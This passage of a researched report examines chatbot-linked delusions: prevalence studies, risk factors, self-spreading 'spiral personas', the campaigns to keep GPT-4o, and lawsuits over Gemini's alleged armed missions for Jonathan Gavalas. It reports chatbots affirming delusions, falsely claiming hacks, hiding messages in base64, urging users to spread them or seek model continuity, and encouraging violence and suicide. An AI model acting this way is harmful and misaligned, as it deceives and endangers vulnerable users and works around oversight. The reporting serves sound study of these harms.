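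The severe ratings could be wrong in either direction. When the team compared the model with human raters, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of the human rating, but moderate and severe are only one level apart. If the model had wrongly rated even a tenth of the moderate cases of reality distortion as severe, the severe count would be more than double the true number.

### Psychiatric records

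Researchers in Denmark searched clinicians' notes on 53,974 patients of one region's psychiatric services, from September 2022 to June 2025, for the words "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" and likely misspellings. They found 181 matching notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these and agreed that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients. Aarhus University's *New research* lists delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders as the most common problems. Delusions accounted for 11 of the 38. Another 32 patients seemed to use chatbots in ways that could help them, such as to learn about their illness or feel less lonely.

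A larger American study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), followed in October 2026. It started with 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. The team searched these patients' notes for AI-related words and kept only patients with a diagnosis of psychosis. In 28 patients, or 0.013 per cent of the original group, chatbot use seemed to have made the psychosis worse. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, so counting every delusion about AI would have doubled the total.

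The team sorted the 28 chatbot users by Torous's four roles. The chatbot amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases, was the object of the delusion in six and set off a new illness in three. One case fitted none of the roles, and the team classed no chatbot as a co-author. This is surprising, because many of the cases in the press involve a story that the user and the chatbot wrote together. But doctors rarely record in their notes who came up with which part of a delusion, so the method could hardly have found co-authors even if there were many.

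Neither hospital system routinely asked about chatbots, so both studies depend on a patient mentioning the chatbot and a clinician writing it down. Both leave out people who never saw a psychiatrist, and the American study also leaves out people with a strange belief but no diagnosis of psychosis, so Brooks might well have been absent from both.

### Why the estimates cannot be merged

| Source | What it counts | Among whom | Period | Rate |
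|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania from any cause | ChatGPT users | One week | 1 in 1,400 |
| Astral Codex Ten, loose | People whose friends or family noticed "AI psychosis" | Respondents' social circles | About a year | 1 in 8,000 |
| Astral Codex Ten, strict | Fully psychotic people with no known earlier risk factor | The same | About a year | 1 in 100,000 |
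| Sharma and colleagues, potential | Conversations with severe potential for reality distortion | Claude conversations | One week | 1 in 1,300 |
| Sharma and colleagues, realised | Conversations in which a false belief seemed to take hold | The same | One week | 1 in 2,100 |
| Aarhus University | Patients whom a chatbot may have harmed in any way | Psychiatric patients in one Danish region | Nearly three years | 1 in 1,400 |
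| Bergson and colleagues | Patients whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to worsen | Mental health patients at one US centre | Over three years | 1 in 7,700 |

The similarity between some of these rates is a coincidence. Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013 per cent converges with OpenAI's estimates, one of which is 0.01 per cent, but their figure is a share of patients over more than three years and OpenAI's is a share of messages. The Danish and OpenAI rates are even closer to each other, but they are just as unrelated.

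The number of people affected is especially hard to estimate from the number of conversations. If everyone had one conversation a day, and the 1 in 1,300 with severe potential for reality distortion were spread randomly among users, about a quarter of users would have at least one in a year. But a person in a spiral has such conversations repeatedly. The 19 people in Moore and colleagues' study averaged about 250 conversations each. If most of the severe conversations come from people like them, very few other users ever have one. Anthropic analyzed each conversation separately, so its study cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

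Alexander's estimates are the easiest to compare with ordinary illness because they count people over a year. Epidemiologists usually find about 25 to 30 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people a year. His strict estimate of 1 per 100,000 would add about 4 per cent to that, too little to show up in most health statistics. His loose estimate is about 12 per 100,000, but a third of those people had been ill beforehand, and more than a quarter had only become eccentric.

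His loose estimate for a whole year is also less than a fifth of OpenAI's estimate for a single week. Some of the difference must come from cases that friends never notice, and some from false alarms. The rest is probably people who would have been psychotic or manic that week anyway and happened to be using ChatGPT.

### Who is susceptible?

An earlier psychiatric illness is the most obvious risk factor, but estimates of how many affected people had one vary widely. Bergson and colleagues found that 16 of their 28 patients had previously been in a psychiatric hospital and 25 had taken psychiatric medication. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports sent to the Human Line between August 2025 and February 2026, of which 102 clearly described delusions. Only 32.4 per cent of the 185 mentioned an earlier mental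 illness, and 5.9 per cent an earlier psychosis. In 44.9 per cent, the raters suspected that this was the person's first mental illness.

The 32.4 per cent is misleading, though. Among people who wrote about themselves, 55 per cent reported an earlier diagnosis. Among relatives and friends writing about someone else, only 9 per cent did, but their form didn't ask about earlier diagnoses. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth for this group. The group is unusual, since it consists of people who blame a chatbot and looked for a place to report it, whereas hospitals mostly see people ill enough to need hospital care. The way each source collects cases affects which kinds of patients appear in it, and Morrin and colleagues say that their reports cannot show how common such harm is.

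Drugs can cause psychosis by themselves, and a chatbot may then make it worse. In the case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors thought the chatbot was one of several factors that had affected the patient's behaviour and willingness to accept treatment, but not the main cause.

Isolation appears in almost every list of risk factors, including the one in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, but the evidence for it is weaker than that suggests. It came up in 57 per cent of the reports to the Human Line, but it was recorded there as a consequence, and the form for relatives asked about it directly. Lonely people probably do turn to chatbots for company, but people absorbed in a chatbot probably also drop their friends. Companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot in those reports,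 though only a fifth of people gave it.

An interest in mysticism is harder still to assess. The Collective Intelligence Project gave about half of its respondents a standard questionnaire on delusion-like thinking, including a tendency to find special meanings in everyday events. People with higher scores were more likely to feel that a chatbot could sense or perceive them. The correlation was 0.52 out of a maximum of 1, which is strong for a survey of this kind. People with higher scores were also more likely to ask chatbots to confirm beliefs that other people had dismissed. It seems plausible that someone who already finds special meanings in everyday events will also find them in a chatbot's replies, but the survey measured the thinking and the chatbot experiences at the same time, so it cannot show which came first.

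### Young adults at raised risk of psychosis

Psychotic disorders often begin in the late teens or early twenties, when many people also use chatbots. In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Buck and Maheux analysed 952 responses to their July 2025 survey of Americans aged 18 to 25. A screening questionnaire about unusual experiences and how distressing they were placed 28 per cent of the sample at raised risk, far more than will ever develop psychosis. A high score only means that a clinician should assess the person further.

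Of the 846 who had used chatbots, 241 were at raised risk and 605 at low risk. The two groups used them quite differently:

| Response | Raised risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Uses chatbots several times a day | 22% | 10% |
| Sees AI as a therapist | 46% | 22% |
| Sees AI as a friend | 51% | 29% |
| Believes AI can reveal that they are special, unique or powerful | 28% | 9% |
| Has discovered hidden truths about the world through AI | 18% | 4% |
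| Learns from AI how others are working to harm them | 17% | 3% |

For each of the 16 statements about delusion-like experiences, 13 to 31 per cent of the raised-risk group agreed, compared with 3 to 15 per cent of the low-risk group. Some of the statements are not very strange. One is that AI is at its core an attempt by powerful people to control the world, which is also a political opinion.

Chatbots may worsen such thinking, or people who already think this way may be more drawn to chatbots. Buck and Maheux cannot tell which, because they surveyed each person only once. People who had never used a chatbot had almost the same average risk score as those who had, which is some evidence that merely using one does not raise the risk.

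The low-risk group matters too, because it is much larger. Sixty-eight people at raised risk believed that AI could reveal how special they were, but so did 53 people at low risk. A company that monitored only the users at raised risk would have missed 44 per cent of the people who held this belief.

Heavy use is the other clear difference, although typical session length did not differ significantly between the two groups. Heavy use is not a requirement either, since Morrin and colleagues found intensive use in only 23 per cent of their reports, and Tan spent an hour or two a day with ChatGPT. How a person regards the chatbot may matter more than how long they use it. In Anthropic's study, realised harm was most strongly linked to treating Claude as an authority and being emotionally attached to it. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users show signs of heightened attachment,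 twice the share with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

### A fixed trait or a passing state?

Most of these risk factors could describe either a lasting trait, as a tendency to see hidden patterns may be, or a temporary state, such as a week without sleep.

Thirty-eight of the people in Alexander's 60 cases had an earlier illness or another major risk factor, which supports the idea that susceptibility is a lasting trait. Alexander suggests that in some people one delusion makes the next more likely, and he compares this with bipolar disorder. Most people sleep more the night after a sleepless one, but a few feel less tired, sleep even less, and can become manic. A delusion may work similarly if the excitement of believing they were chosen to save the world keeps the person awake, and lack of sleep then makes their thinking worse.

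But the same comparison also supports the idea that susceptibility can be temporary, since people with bipolar disorder can be well for years until something disturbs their sleep. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that drug use, trauma, sleep deprivation, a fever or an illness such as schizophrenia can trigger psychosis. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 article on chatbot safety, describes users who drift towards delusion over days or weeks, and suggests that poor sleep and withdrawal from other people may come first.

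The stage of an illness may matter too. Bergson and colleagues found that 61 per cent of patients whose psychosis a chatbot had worsened were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18 per cent of psychotic patients who used AI for harmless things such as recipes. The groups are tiny, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. People who have been through psychosis before may be better at recognising it, or doctors may ask more questions when someone falls ill for the first time. Kwame McKenzie, a psychiatrist quoted in Știrile ProTV's Romanian news report *Cercetătorii trag un semnal de alarmă*, also thinks that the early stages may be the risky ones, and adds that many people with "pre-psychotic" thinking never develop psychosis.

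Alexander also offers an explanation that does not require mental illness. He thinks most people reject absurd ideas because their friends would laugh at them, not because they have worked out why the ideas are false. Someone who spends most of their social life with a chatbot loses this protection. In *folie à deux*, separating the second person from the first usually cures the second, and Brooks's belief likewise collapsed within an hour after he got a neutral answer from elsewhere. If Alexander is right, a divorce, a move to a new city or a long illness could make a fairly ordinary person susceptible for a while.

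People probably differ in how easily they become delusional, and their circumstances make it more or less likely at a given time. Circumstances alone cannot explain it, because millions of people are sleepless, lonely and talking to chatbots at any given time, and very few of them come to believe that they are prophets. The chatbot matters as well. In most of the reports to the Human Line that gave a start date, the harm began between April and September 2025, around the time of GPT-4o's most sycophantic update and ChatGPT's expanded memory. This evidence is only suggestive, since the survey opened in August 2025, when people would have remembered recent events best.

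The size of the susceptible tail depends heavily on which account is right. The following estimates assume that OpenAI's figure of 0.07 per cent is accurate and stays the same all year. If the same people show signs every week, 0.07 per cent of users are affected in a year. If each episode lasts four months, the median in the reports to Morrin and colleagues, the share is 0.28 per cent, or more than two million people. If each lasts a week and never returns, it is 3.6 per cent, or 29 million. The last figure is an upper limit and surely far too high, but any figure above 0.07 per cent means that the people in the tail keep changing. An AI looking for human agents would then find new people there every month, and many of them, like Brooks, would have no psychiatric history to identify them in advance.

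## How do belief systems written by chatbots spread between people?

Brooks and Tan developed their beliefs mostly in private, and the beliefs spread no further once they recovered. Other users have tried to pass theirs on. In the spring of 2025, people began to post long mystical texts that their chatbots had written, and some readers pasted these into their own chatbots. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, Adele Lopez calls the characters in these texts "spiral personas". These personas claim to be awake, talk constantly about spirals and recursion (a process that feeds back into itself), and prompt users to spread them.

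### Lopez's search of Reddit

In September 2025 or shortly before, Lopez looked through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, without AI help in case a chatbot distorted the results. Lopez originally wanted to find out what chatbots were doing with users who had become psychotic. But most of the people posting these texts turned out not to be psychotic, and many cases looked fairly benign.

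Lopez describes a typical case month by month. In April 2025 a user, sometimes with a long-dormant Reddit account, reports that ChatGPT has "awakened". In May the user introduces the persona on forums about AI sentience, with a few words of their own followed by a long manifesto from the chatbot. The user and persona call themselves a "dyad" and sign their posts jointly, and the relationship often becomes romantic. The user stops posting about their earlier interests. In June they start a project, such as a website or a campaign for AI rights. By July the chatbot is writing almost every comment, and users paste in each other's replies so that two personas can talk. In August, after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, the posting begins to decline.

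This account is a composite, and Lopez says the timing varies and the order is partly for the sake of the story. The later stages are also less typical than the post suggests. It calls the projects "a very consistent development", but Lopez's update, CivAI's *Parasitic AI* (2026), reports them in about 30 per cent of cases. That is still a lot of people, given how much work a project takes.

It is hard to say how common this is, because Lopez looked for a particular pattern in public posts and does not report how many accounts fitted it. The search would also miss anyone with the same kind of persona who never posted about it. Lopez lists the strongest predictors as heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. These are impressions, since there was no comparison group of other Reddit users. Lopez found these people through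 their mystical posts, so an interest in mysticism was almost certain to show up among them.

### Seeds, spores and Spiralism

A seed is a short prompt that evokes a spiral persona in someone else's chatbot. A spore is one or more files that preserve a particular persona so its user can revive it in a new conversation or on another company's model. Most people make spores for their own use, though some publish them, and users share guides detailed enough for people with no technical skills.

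One commenter under Lopez's post described doing something similar after setting out to study personas. The commenter passed transcripts between several models and had the chatbot condense its persona into a short text. The same character reappeared in Gemini, Claude and other chatbots, although models that reason at length before answering tended to drop it. From April to late June the commenter ate little, felt invincible and believed that the AI had a direct connection to their brain. Lopez replied that "mania" seemed a better word than "psychosis" for the typical case.

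Lopez calls the quasi-religious outlook in these texts "Spiralism". The Spiral stands for AI unity, self-awareness and growth. "The Flame" is the chatbot's self-awareness, and the user may be given the title "Flamebearer". "The Ache" is the supposed pain of losing all continuity when a conversation ends. Lopez is unsure whether this is a shared doctrine or only a set of recurring themes.

### Contagion or a common source?

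Nearly all of the many people who began posting similar texts were using the same model, which could have produced similar texts for each of them separately. The similarity alone therefore doesn't show that they were copying one another.

The timing suggests that the model was important. Lopez found almost no cases of this kind before January 2025, a small number over the next few months, and then a sudden burst at the start of April, mainly among users of GPT-4o. Contagion usually builds more gradually. Lopez mainly suspects an update to GPT-4o on 27 March. The notoriously sycophantic update came about four weeks later, too late to have started the burst, and ChatGPT's expanded memory also arrived slightly after the burst began.

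Some users were upset to find "their" insights in other people's posts and concluded that someone had stolen them, which suggests they had not knowingly copied anything. In the CivAI update, Lopez reports that most personas seemed to appear without a seed and that GPT-4o would produce Spiralism with little prompting. Other models have similar tendencies. Anthropic found that when its model Claude Opus 4 talked to itself, the conversation often drifted towards mysticism, in one case with a row of spiral emojis. John David Pressman, another commenter on the original post, shared a similar passage from Meta's Llama 2 as early as September 2023.

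There is also some evidence for copying. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and they evoked the right sort of persona about half the time. But Lopez did not report trying ordinary mystical prompts for comparison, so it is unclear how much the seeds added. One commenter compared the seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. A prion passes on very little information, because the other protein could already fold that way. A seed may likewise only trigger something the model could already do.

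People probably pass on the practices around the texts, such as how to make a spore and where to post it, along with the idea that a persona needs saving. The model can generate the mystical language anew each time. If so, deleting every seed on the internet would slow the spread but not stop it.

Many of the manifestos are also explicitly intended to get into the training data of future models, so that those models will produce Spiralism too. Nobody has shown that this has worked, and it would be difficult to show because models were already writing this way before the manifestos existed.

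### What spreads, the persona or the text?

A few months after Lopez's first post, Raymond Douglas's *Persona Parasitology* examined what would follow if these personas really are like parasites. Douglas argues that the parasite is the pattern of text that gets copied, which can survive in both models and people, and that the persona is more like a symptom of infection.

So a persona's apparent character is a poor guide to how harmful the pattern is. A text that evokes a gentle, frightened persona may spread well because people want to help it. Douglas adds that this would be true even if the persona were sincere, or really did suffer. An exchange that Lopez decoded for the CivAI update illustrates how a persona can seem benign while the pattern may be harmful. Two chatbots, whose users pasted messages between them, had switched to base64, a standard encoding that looks like gibberish but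 that anyone can decode. Their messages laid down rules against lethal force and for the protection of children. A later message contained a posting schedule and a list of roles for human recruits. Lopez presumes that the users no longer knew what they were passing on, and gives no sign that anyone followed the schedule.

Douglas then borrows a standard idea from the study of parasites. A parasite can gain by taking more from its host, but if it disables the host too early, it will not spread. How much harm it can afford to do therefore depends on how it gets to the next host. Douglas applies this to four routes:

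| Route | What the pattern needs from the user | Predicted harm to the user |
|---|---|---|
| A long private relationship | To keep coming back for months | Low, possibly even a benefit |
| Posting to other people | To be well enough to post | Higher, though visibly ill people may persuade fewer readers |
| Future training data | To upload a text once | Potentially the highest |
| Chatbot to chatbot | Nothing, if no human passes on the messages | Unclear, as nothing selects against harm |

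The predictions cover patterns shaped by many rounds of copying, not a first-time spiral like Brooks's, which was private and still did a lot of damage. A first-time spiral has not gone through selection, so there is no reason to expect it to be mild.

Douglas also predicts that the pattern will split into distinct strains, each specialised for one route. Features that help it spread, such as requests for continuity and AI rights, should persist, while decorative ones such as spirals may change. If companies suppress the personas, subtler ones should appear within months. Douglas proposes checking for separate strains in late 2026. It would count against the theory, Douglas writes, if everything still looked the same then or if the same personas used several routes at once.

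No one seems to have checked this systematically yet. Lopez's typical case already fails the second test, because the same persona has a private relationship with the user, recruits on Reddit and writes manifestos for future models. But that was in 2025, when strains had had little time to separate. Douglas accepts that a small population may go through too few generations for selection to have much effect, and that people can mix texts more freely than parasites can mix genes. Companies also replace their models every few months, which could wipe out a strain before it adapts. For now, the theory is mainly a reason not to judge these texts by how kind they sound.

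### Parasites or believers?

The commenter nostalgebraist objected to Lopez's whole comparison. Someone who sincerely believed that a conscious being was trapped in a chatbot and needed their help might well post strange texts on Reddit for its sake, and would have less time for old hobbies. The belief may be false, but the behaviour makes sense given the belief, and nostalgebraist calls it "misguided altruism".

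The comment then describes an imaginary account of Christianity as an infectious text, whose hosts begin to use odd words, try to infect others, and put up large buildings where they read the text to each other. This could all be accurate, but it would leave out the main reason for the behaviour, which is that Christians believe the text is true. Another commenter defended the parasite view on the grounds that claims of sentience will spread whether or not they are true. In reply, nostalgebraist said that people share very little of what they read in ChatGPT, so any theory has to explain why they chose to share these claims.

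Lopez answered that a user's good intentions do not make the persona harmless. Some fungi change an ant's behaviour so that the ant spreads their spores, and they would still be parasites if the ant enjoyed it. Lopez also thinks altruism is only part of the motive. Most of these users take Spiralism at least somewhat seriously and feel hopeful about it. They also have an inflated sense of their own importance, which Lopez believes the chatbot planted and then reinforced, though other commenters suspected it was there already.

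Lopez is right about the intentions, since people can harm themselves for generous reasons. But hope and a sense of importance are also states of mind, so the rest of Lopez's answer explains the behaviour much as nostalgebraist wanted. The recoveries in the CivAI update also fit the belief-based account, because people recovered after finding reasons to doubt the chatbot's claims, whereas an ant cannot get rid of the fungus by finding out about it. One person believed for six months that their chatbot might be conscious, until a newer Claude model challenged its claims and the chatbot said it had been trying to please them. Another apologised on Reddit for all their earlier posts after realising that none of the claims were accurate.

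The word "parasite" also makes the harm seem better established than it is. Lopez classes most spiral personas as parasitic mainly because they reinforce false beliefs. If that is enough, any persona that wrongly persuades its user that it is conscious counts as parasitic, even if the user is otherwise fine. In reply to nostalgebraist, Lopez says the label is only for cases of tangible harm, but does not say how many there are. Lopez is not entirely hostile to the personas, and has offered to archive them for users who feel bad about leaving them.

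If nostalgebraist is right, someone could work for a persona for months because of an ordinary mistaken belief, with no sign of psychosis or mania. Estimates like OpenAI's 0.07 per cent would miss most such people, so there could be more potential human agents than people who are ill.

### The campaign to restore GPT-4o

When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. This is the clearest case of users acting together to keep a model running, and it did not depend on Spiralism. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X from 6 to 14 August. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13 per cent showed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, which includes relying on the model for work but also feeling validated or understood by it.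 One user, whose companion was called Rui, insisted that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Others wrote about creative businesses that had relied on the model.

The posts in this sample came from a small group of 381 accounts, and the ten most active wrote 28 per cent of them. Many of the posts addressed Sam Altman directly, and users also filled his question-and-answer session on Reddit with requests to bring back 4o. He replied, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and paying users had the model back within days.

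OpenAI later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their creative work to another model. It also said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot is.

In late September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Users petitioned against this safety measure too, but OpenAI kept it.

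GPT-4o may have written some of the campaign's messages itself. The CivAI update reports that an OpenAI employee known as roon wrote that people had sent requests to bring the model back and that "many of the messages are clearly written by 4o". He was judging only by their style, and he disliked the model and later wrote that he hoped it would die soon. Even if he was right, people who use a chatbot for all their writing would naturally use it for a protest letter, so the messages do not show that GPT-4o initiated the protest. That depends on whether such models pursue goals at all.

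The best evidence on how many of the protesters were acting for the model's sake comes from *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), which collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family as the disputed one, to sort the 57,419 posts that made sense without further context. About 22 per cent demanded that OpenAI explain itself or take responsibility, and 20 per cent asked for access to GPT-4o. Only 6 per cent made broader claims about rights and welfare, which included the rights of users as well as AI systems.

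Most of the posts therefore read more like customer complaints than appeals for a suffering being. Some people who asked for access may have had the model's welfare in mind without saying so. The sorting may also contain errors, since Wu has so far checked only the labels for users' reasons, on a sample of 200 posts, and not the labels for their demands. Still, personal attachment clearly mattered. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 per cent cited trust or a continuing relationship, the most common reason. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests treating the protest as grief and not as a rational judgement about lost capability, but Lai's and Wu's findings indicate that it was a mixture of the two.

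### The 2026 retirement

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good. This time the campaign was better organised. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Reddit users planned street protests at the company's San Francisco headquarters and in other cities. During a live podcast with Altman, the host said thousands of messages about GPT-4o were coming in. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users had begun to build replacements through OpenAI's service for developers, where the model was still available. Another group argued in a petition, *Open Source GPT-4o*, that the model was assistive technology for neurodivergent people, and urged supporters to file disability complaints with the US Department of Justice.

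OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o on the grounds that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, which Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated at about 100,000 people. Campaigners called the figure misleading, because free users could not select the model and the system kept switching paying users to GPT-5. OpenAI still retired the model on 13 February. It is unclear why the campaign succeeded in August but failed in February, though by then OpenAI had warmer models to offer and most users had switched to them.

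On 28 February about thirty people held a vigil outside the headquarters, with placards and several hundred paper cranes. The campaign was still going in October, eight months after the model was withdrawn, according to ITHome's Chinese-language report *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续*. The main petition, which dates from April 2025, had 23,930 signatures. A newer one, with 472, asked OpenAI to release the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that other people could preserve and study it. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation had made a similar request and asked OpenAI at least to promise not to delete the weights. OpenAI had not responded.

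A few thousand vocal users got a model back within a week in 2025, but a larger and more persistent effort achieved almost nothing in 2026. The 2025 case shows that a small share of users can sway a company when it has no strong reason to refuse. Those users were also paying customers with an ordinary complaint, which probably helped them more than any devotion to the model.

Spiral personas depend less on OpenAI's decisions. Most of the cases Lopez found began with GPT-4o, but other large models can keep a persona going, and nobody can recall models that people have downloaded. In March 2026, Lopez reported in a CivAI update that about half of the accounts under observation had stopped posting Spiral material since August 2025. The other half were apparently still posting, and no newer count seems to exist. Lopez links the drop to the withdrawal of GPT-4o, though paying users had it back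 within days, and some people would have lost interest over seven months anyway.

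## Have users carried out physical actions at a chatbot's direction?

At least one user seems to have carried out physical actions at a chatbot's direction. The people who campaigned for GPT-4o apparently acted on their own initiative. Brooks contacted the National Security Agency at ChatGPT's urging, but he only had to send messages. Some of an AI's possible goals would require people to act in person. The clearest evidence that a chatbot can get someone to do this is the case of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man from Jupiter, Florida, who died by suicide in October 2025. In March 2026 his father, Joel, sued Google, alleging that its chatbot Gemini had sent his son on armed missions and then encouraged him to kill himself.

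### Jonathan Gavalas and Gemini

Gavalas worked for his father's debt relief business. According to the Miami Herald's *Lawsuit*, the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, described him as a normal man with no history of mental illness. TIME (2026) found police and court records showing that officers had arrested him in January 2025 for battery against his wife. She said he had thrown her to the floor after she asked for a divorce. He pleaded not guilty. The police affidavit also mentioned a "prior history of domestic violence".

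Gavalas started using Gemini in August 2025 for shopping, writing and travel plans. On 12 August he tried Gemini Live, a voice service that responds to emotion in the speaker's voice, and told it that it was "way too real". The next day Google gave Gemini a full memory of earlier conversations. Within days he was paying $250 a month for Google's most capable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Some of what happened next is disputed. According to the lawsuit, Gemini took on a persona that Gavalas had never requested. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) reports that the family alleges Gemini talked as though it were deflecting asteroids from the Earth and called Gavalas its "husband" and "king".

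The chat logs suggest that Gavalas contributed more than this implies. His father found them on his computer about two weeks after his death. To Vima's *Gemini said they could only be together if he killed himself*, a Wall Street Journal story based on the transcripts, reports that the logs filled 2,000 printed pages, that Gavalas and the chatbot discussed whether AI could be sentient, and that he chose the persona's name, Xia. NDTV reports that he repeatedly steered the conversation into fiction and that Gemini often followed, though Gemini also cast him as a "spy" who would help it in the human world. On one day they exchanged more than 1,000 messages.

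The lawsuit alleges that by September Gemini was telling him that federal agents were watching him and that his father was a foreign intelligence asset. When he sent a photo of a car's number plate, Gemini replied as if it had looked the number up, and said the agents had followed him home. Gemini also claimed to have broken into a government file server. ChatGPT had told Brooks that it was reporting their conversation to OpenAI. In both cases the chatbot claimed to have acted outside the conversation, which made the story harder for the user to check.

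### The trips to Doral

According to the lawsuit, Gemini gave Gavalas his first mission on 29 September. It directed him to drive about 90 minutes to a storage centre in Doral, near Miami International Airport, and intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot that Gemini would use as its body. He was then to stage a "catastrophic accident" that would destroy the truck and leave no witnesses. The robot was imaginary, but the storage centre and the companies that Gemini named were real.

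Gavalas went there with knives and tactical gear, but no truck came. According to Beck, a reporter who covers federal court cases, when Gavalas reported this, Gemini allegedly told him that the Department of Homeland Security had detected him and used the word "abort" to call off the mission. Gavalas then drove home.

The missing truck was good evidence that the story was false, but Gemini explained it as further evidence of a conspiracy. Two days later, Gavalas went back. This time the body was supposedly a medical mannequin in one of the storage rooms. He tried to get in, but that mission failed too.

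On 2 October he killed himself at home. The lawsuit alleges that Gemini presented death as a way for them to be together and kept encouraging him after he wrote that he was terrified.

News reports disagree about how close he came to killing anyone else. The headline of *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) says he resisted the call for a mass-casualty event. The Spokesman-Review says he never went through with the attack because the truck never appeared. The second version fits the allegations better, since none of the quoted messages shows him refusing. But nobody knows what he would have done if a truck had come. Driving to a storage centre with knives is a much smaller step than killing a stranger, and he might have turned back. The danger was still real, because an ordinary delivery truck could have arrived while he was there.

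He doesn't seem to have done everything Gemini suggested. It allegedly urged him to buy guns illegally and proposed a "psychological strike" on Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The reports describe him carrying knives but don't mention a gun purchase or any move against Pichai.

Going to Doral armed put his agreement with prosecutors at risk. Under the agreement, which he had signed that September, prosecutors would drop the battery charge if he met certain conditions, including having no access to weapons. He had already broken it ten days before the trip, however, by driving with a long-expired licence.

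His death, the criminal case and the existence of the logs are well established. The trips are less well established because accounts of them come from the lawsuit and the logs, and therefore largely from what Gavalas told Gemini at the time. He had no obvious reason to invent the trips, but no court has tested the evidence.

### The account flags and Google's reply

The lawsuit says that Google's systems attached 38 "sensitive query" flags to Gavalas's account in five weeks. Google never restricted the account, even after he uploaded photos of knives and a video of himself crying. If the number is right, software repeatedly detected something worrying in the conversations, but this does not show that anyone at Google knew about the missions. Edelson himself told O'Brien it was unclear whether the most alarming conversations ever reached human reviewers.

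Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* says that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and repeatedly pointed him to a crisis line. The company adds that it designed Gemini not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm, and that AI models are not perfect. It also told reporters that the conversations were part of a long fantasy role-play.

According to the lawsuit, Gavalas asked Gemini in August whether their exchange was a role-playing experience. Gemini allegedly said no and called his question a "classic dissociation response", treating a sensible doubt as a symptom.

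The logs partly support both sides. NDTV counts at least 12 attempts by Gemini to intervene. Engadget's *Gemini encouraged a man to commit suicide*, which draws on the Journal's review, says that Gemini reminded Gavalas several times that it was an AI in a role-play and gave him a crisis line, but then resumed the scenarios. The reminders contradict the lawsuit's claim, quoted in CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man*, that Google designed Gemini "to never break character". They do not help Google much, though, because Gemini contradicted them when it gave Gavalas another mission. One referral to a crisis line came in their final conversations, but the reports do not date most of the other interventions, so it is unclear how many he had seen before he first drove to Doral.

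Google may be right that Gemini was generating role-play. In a spy story, the next line is often an order, which is dangerous to someone who doesn't know it is part of a story. Role-play could therefore explain why Gemini wrote the missions without explaining why Gavalas carried them out.

### The motion to dismiss

In mid-May 2026 Google asked the federal court in San Jose, California, to dismiss the case. It argued that the family's complaints about Gemini's design are really about what Gemini wrote, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026). Product liability law developed for physical goods, and Google says courts have consistently refused to extend it to ideas and their effect on listeners, partly because the First Amendment protects free speech. Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports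 that the company also sees no basis for the father's claims under California's unfair competition law.

The motion makes one new factual claim. Beck reports that, according to Google, Gemini once tried to end the conversation over concern for Gavalas's safety, and he replied that it had misinterpreted him. If so, a safeguard worked briefly, until he persuaded Gemini to continue.

The family's lawyers answered in June that Gemini's outputs "are not speech at all", as MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026) reports. No ruling seems to have been reported since. A ruling for the family would not establish that the missions happened as described, because at this stage a US judge generally assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim.

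### Stein-Erik Soelberg

In 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, of Greenwich, Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. He had posted many hours of material online about his conversations with a ChatGPT persona he called "Bobby". Online Journalism Awards' *The dangerous consequences of chatbot delusions* describes the case as the first documented killing linked to a chatbot.

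Adams's heirs are suing OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft. They allege that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at his mother. O'Brien's short summary of the case mentions no reply from either company and no message in which ChatGPT proposed the killing or told Soelberg how to carry it out.

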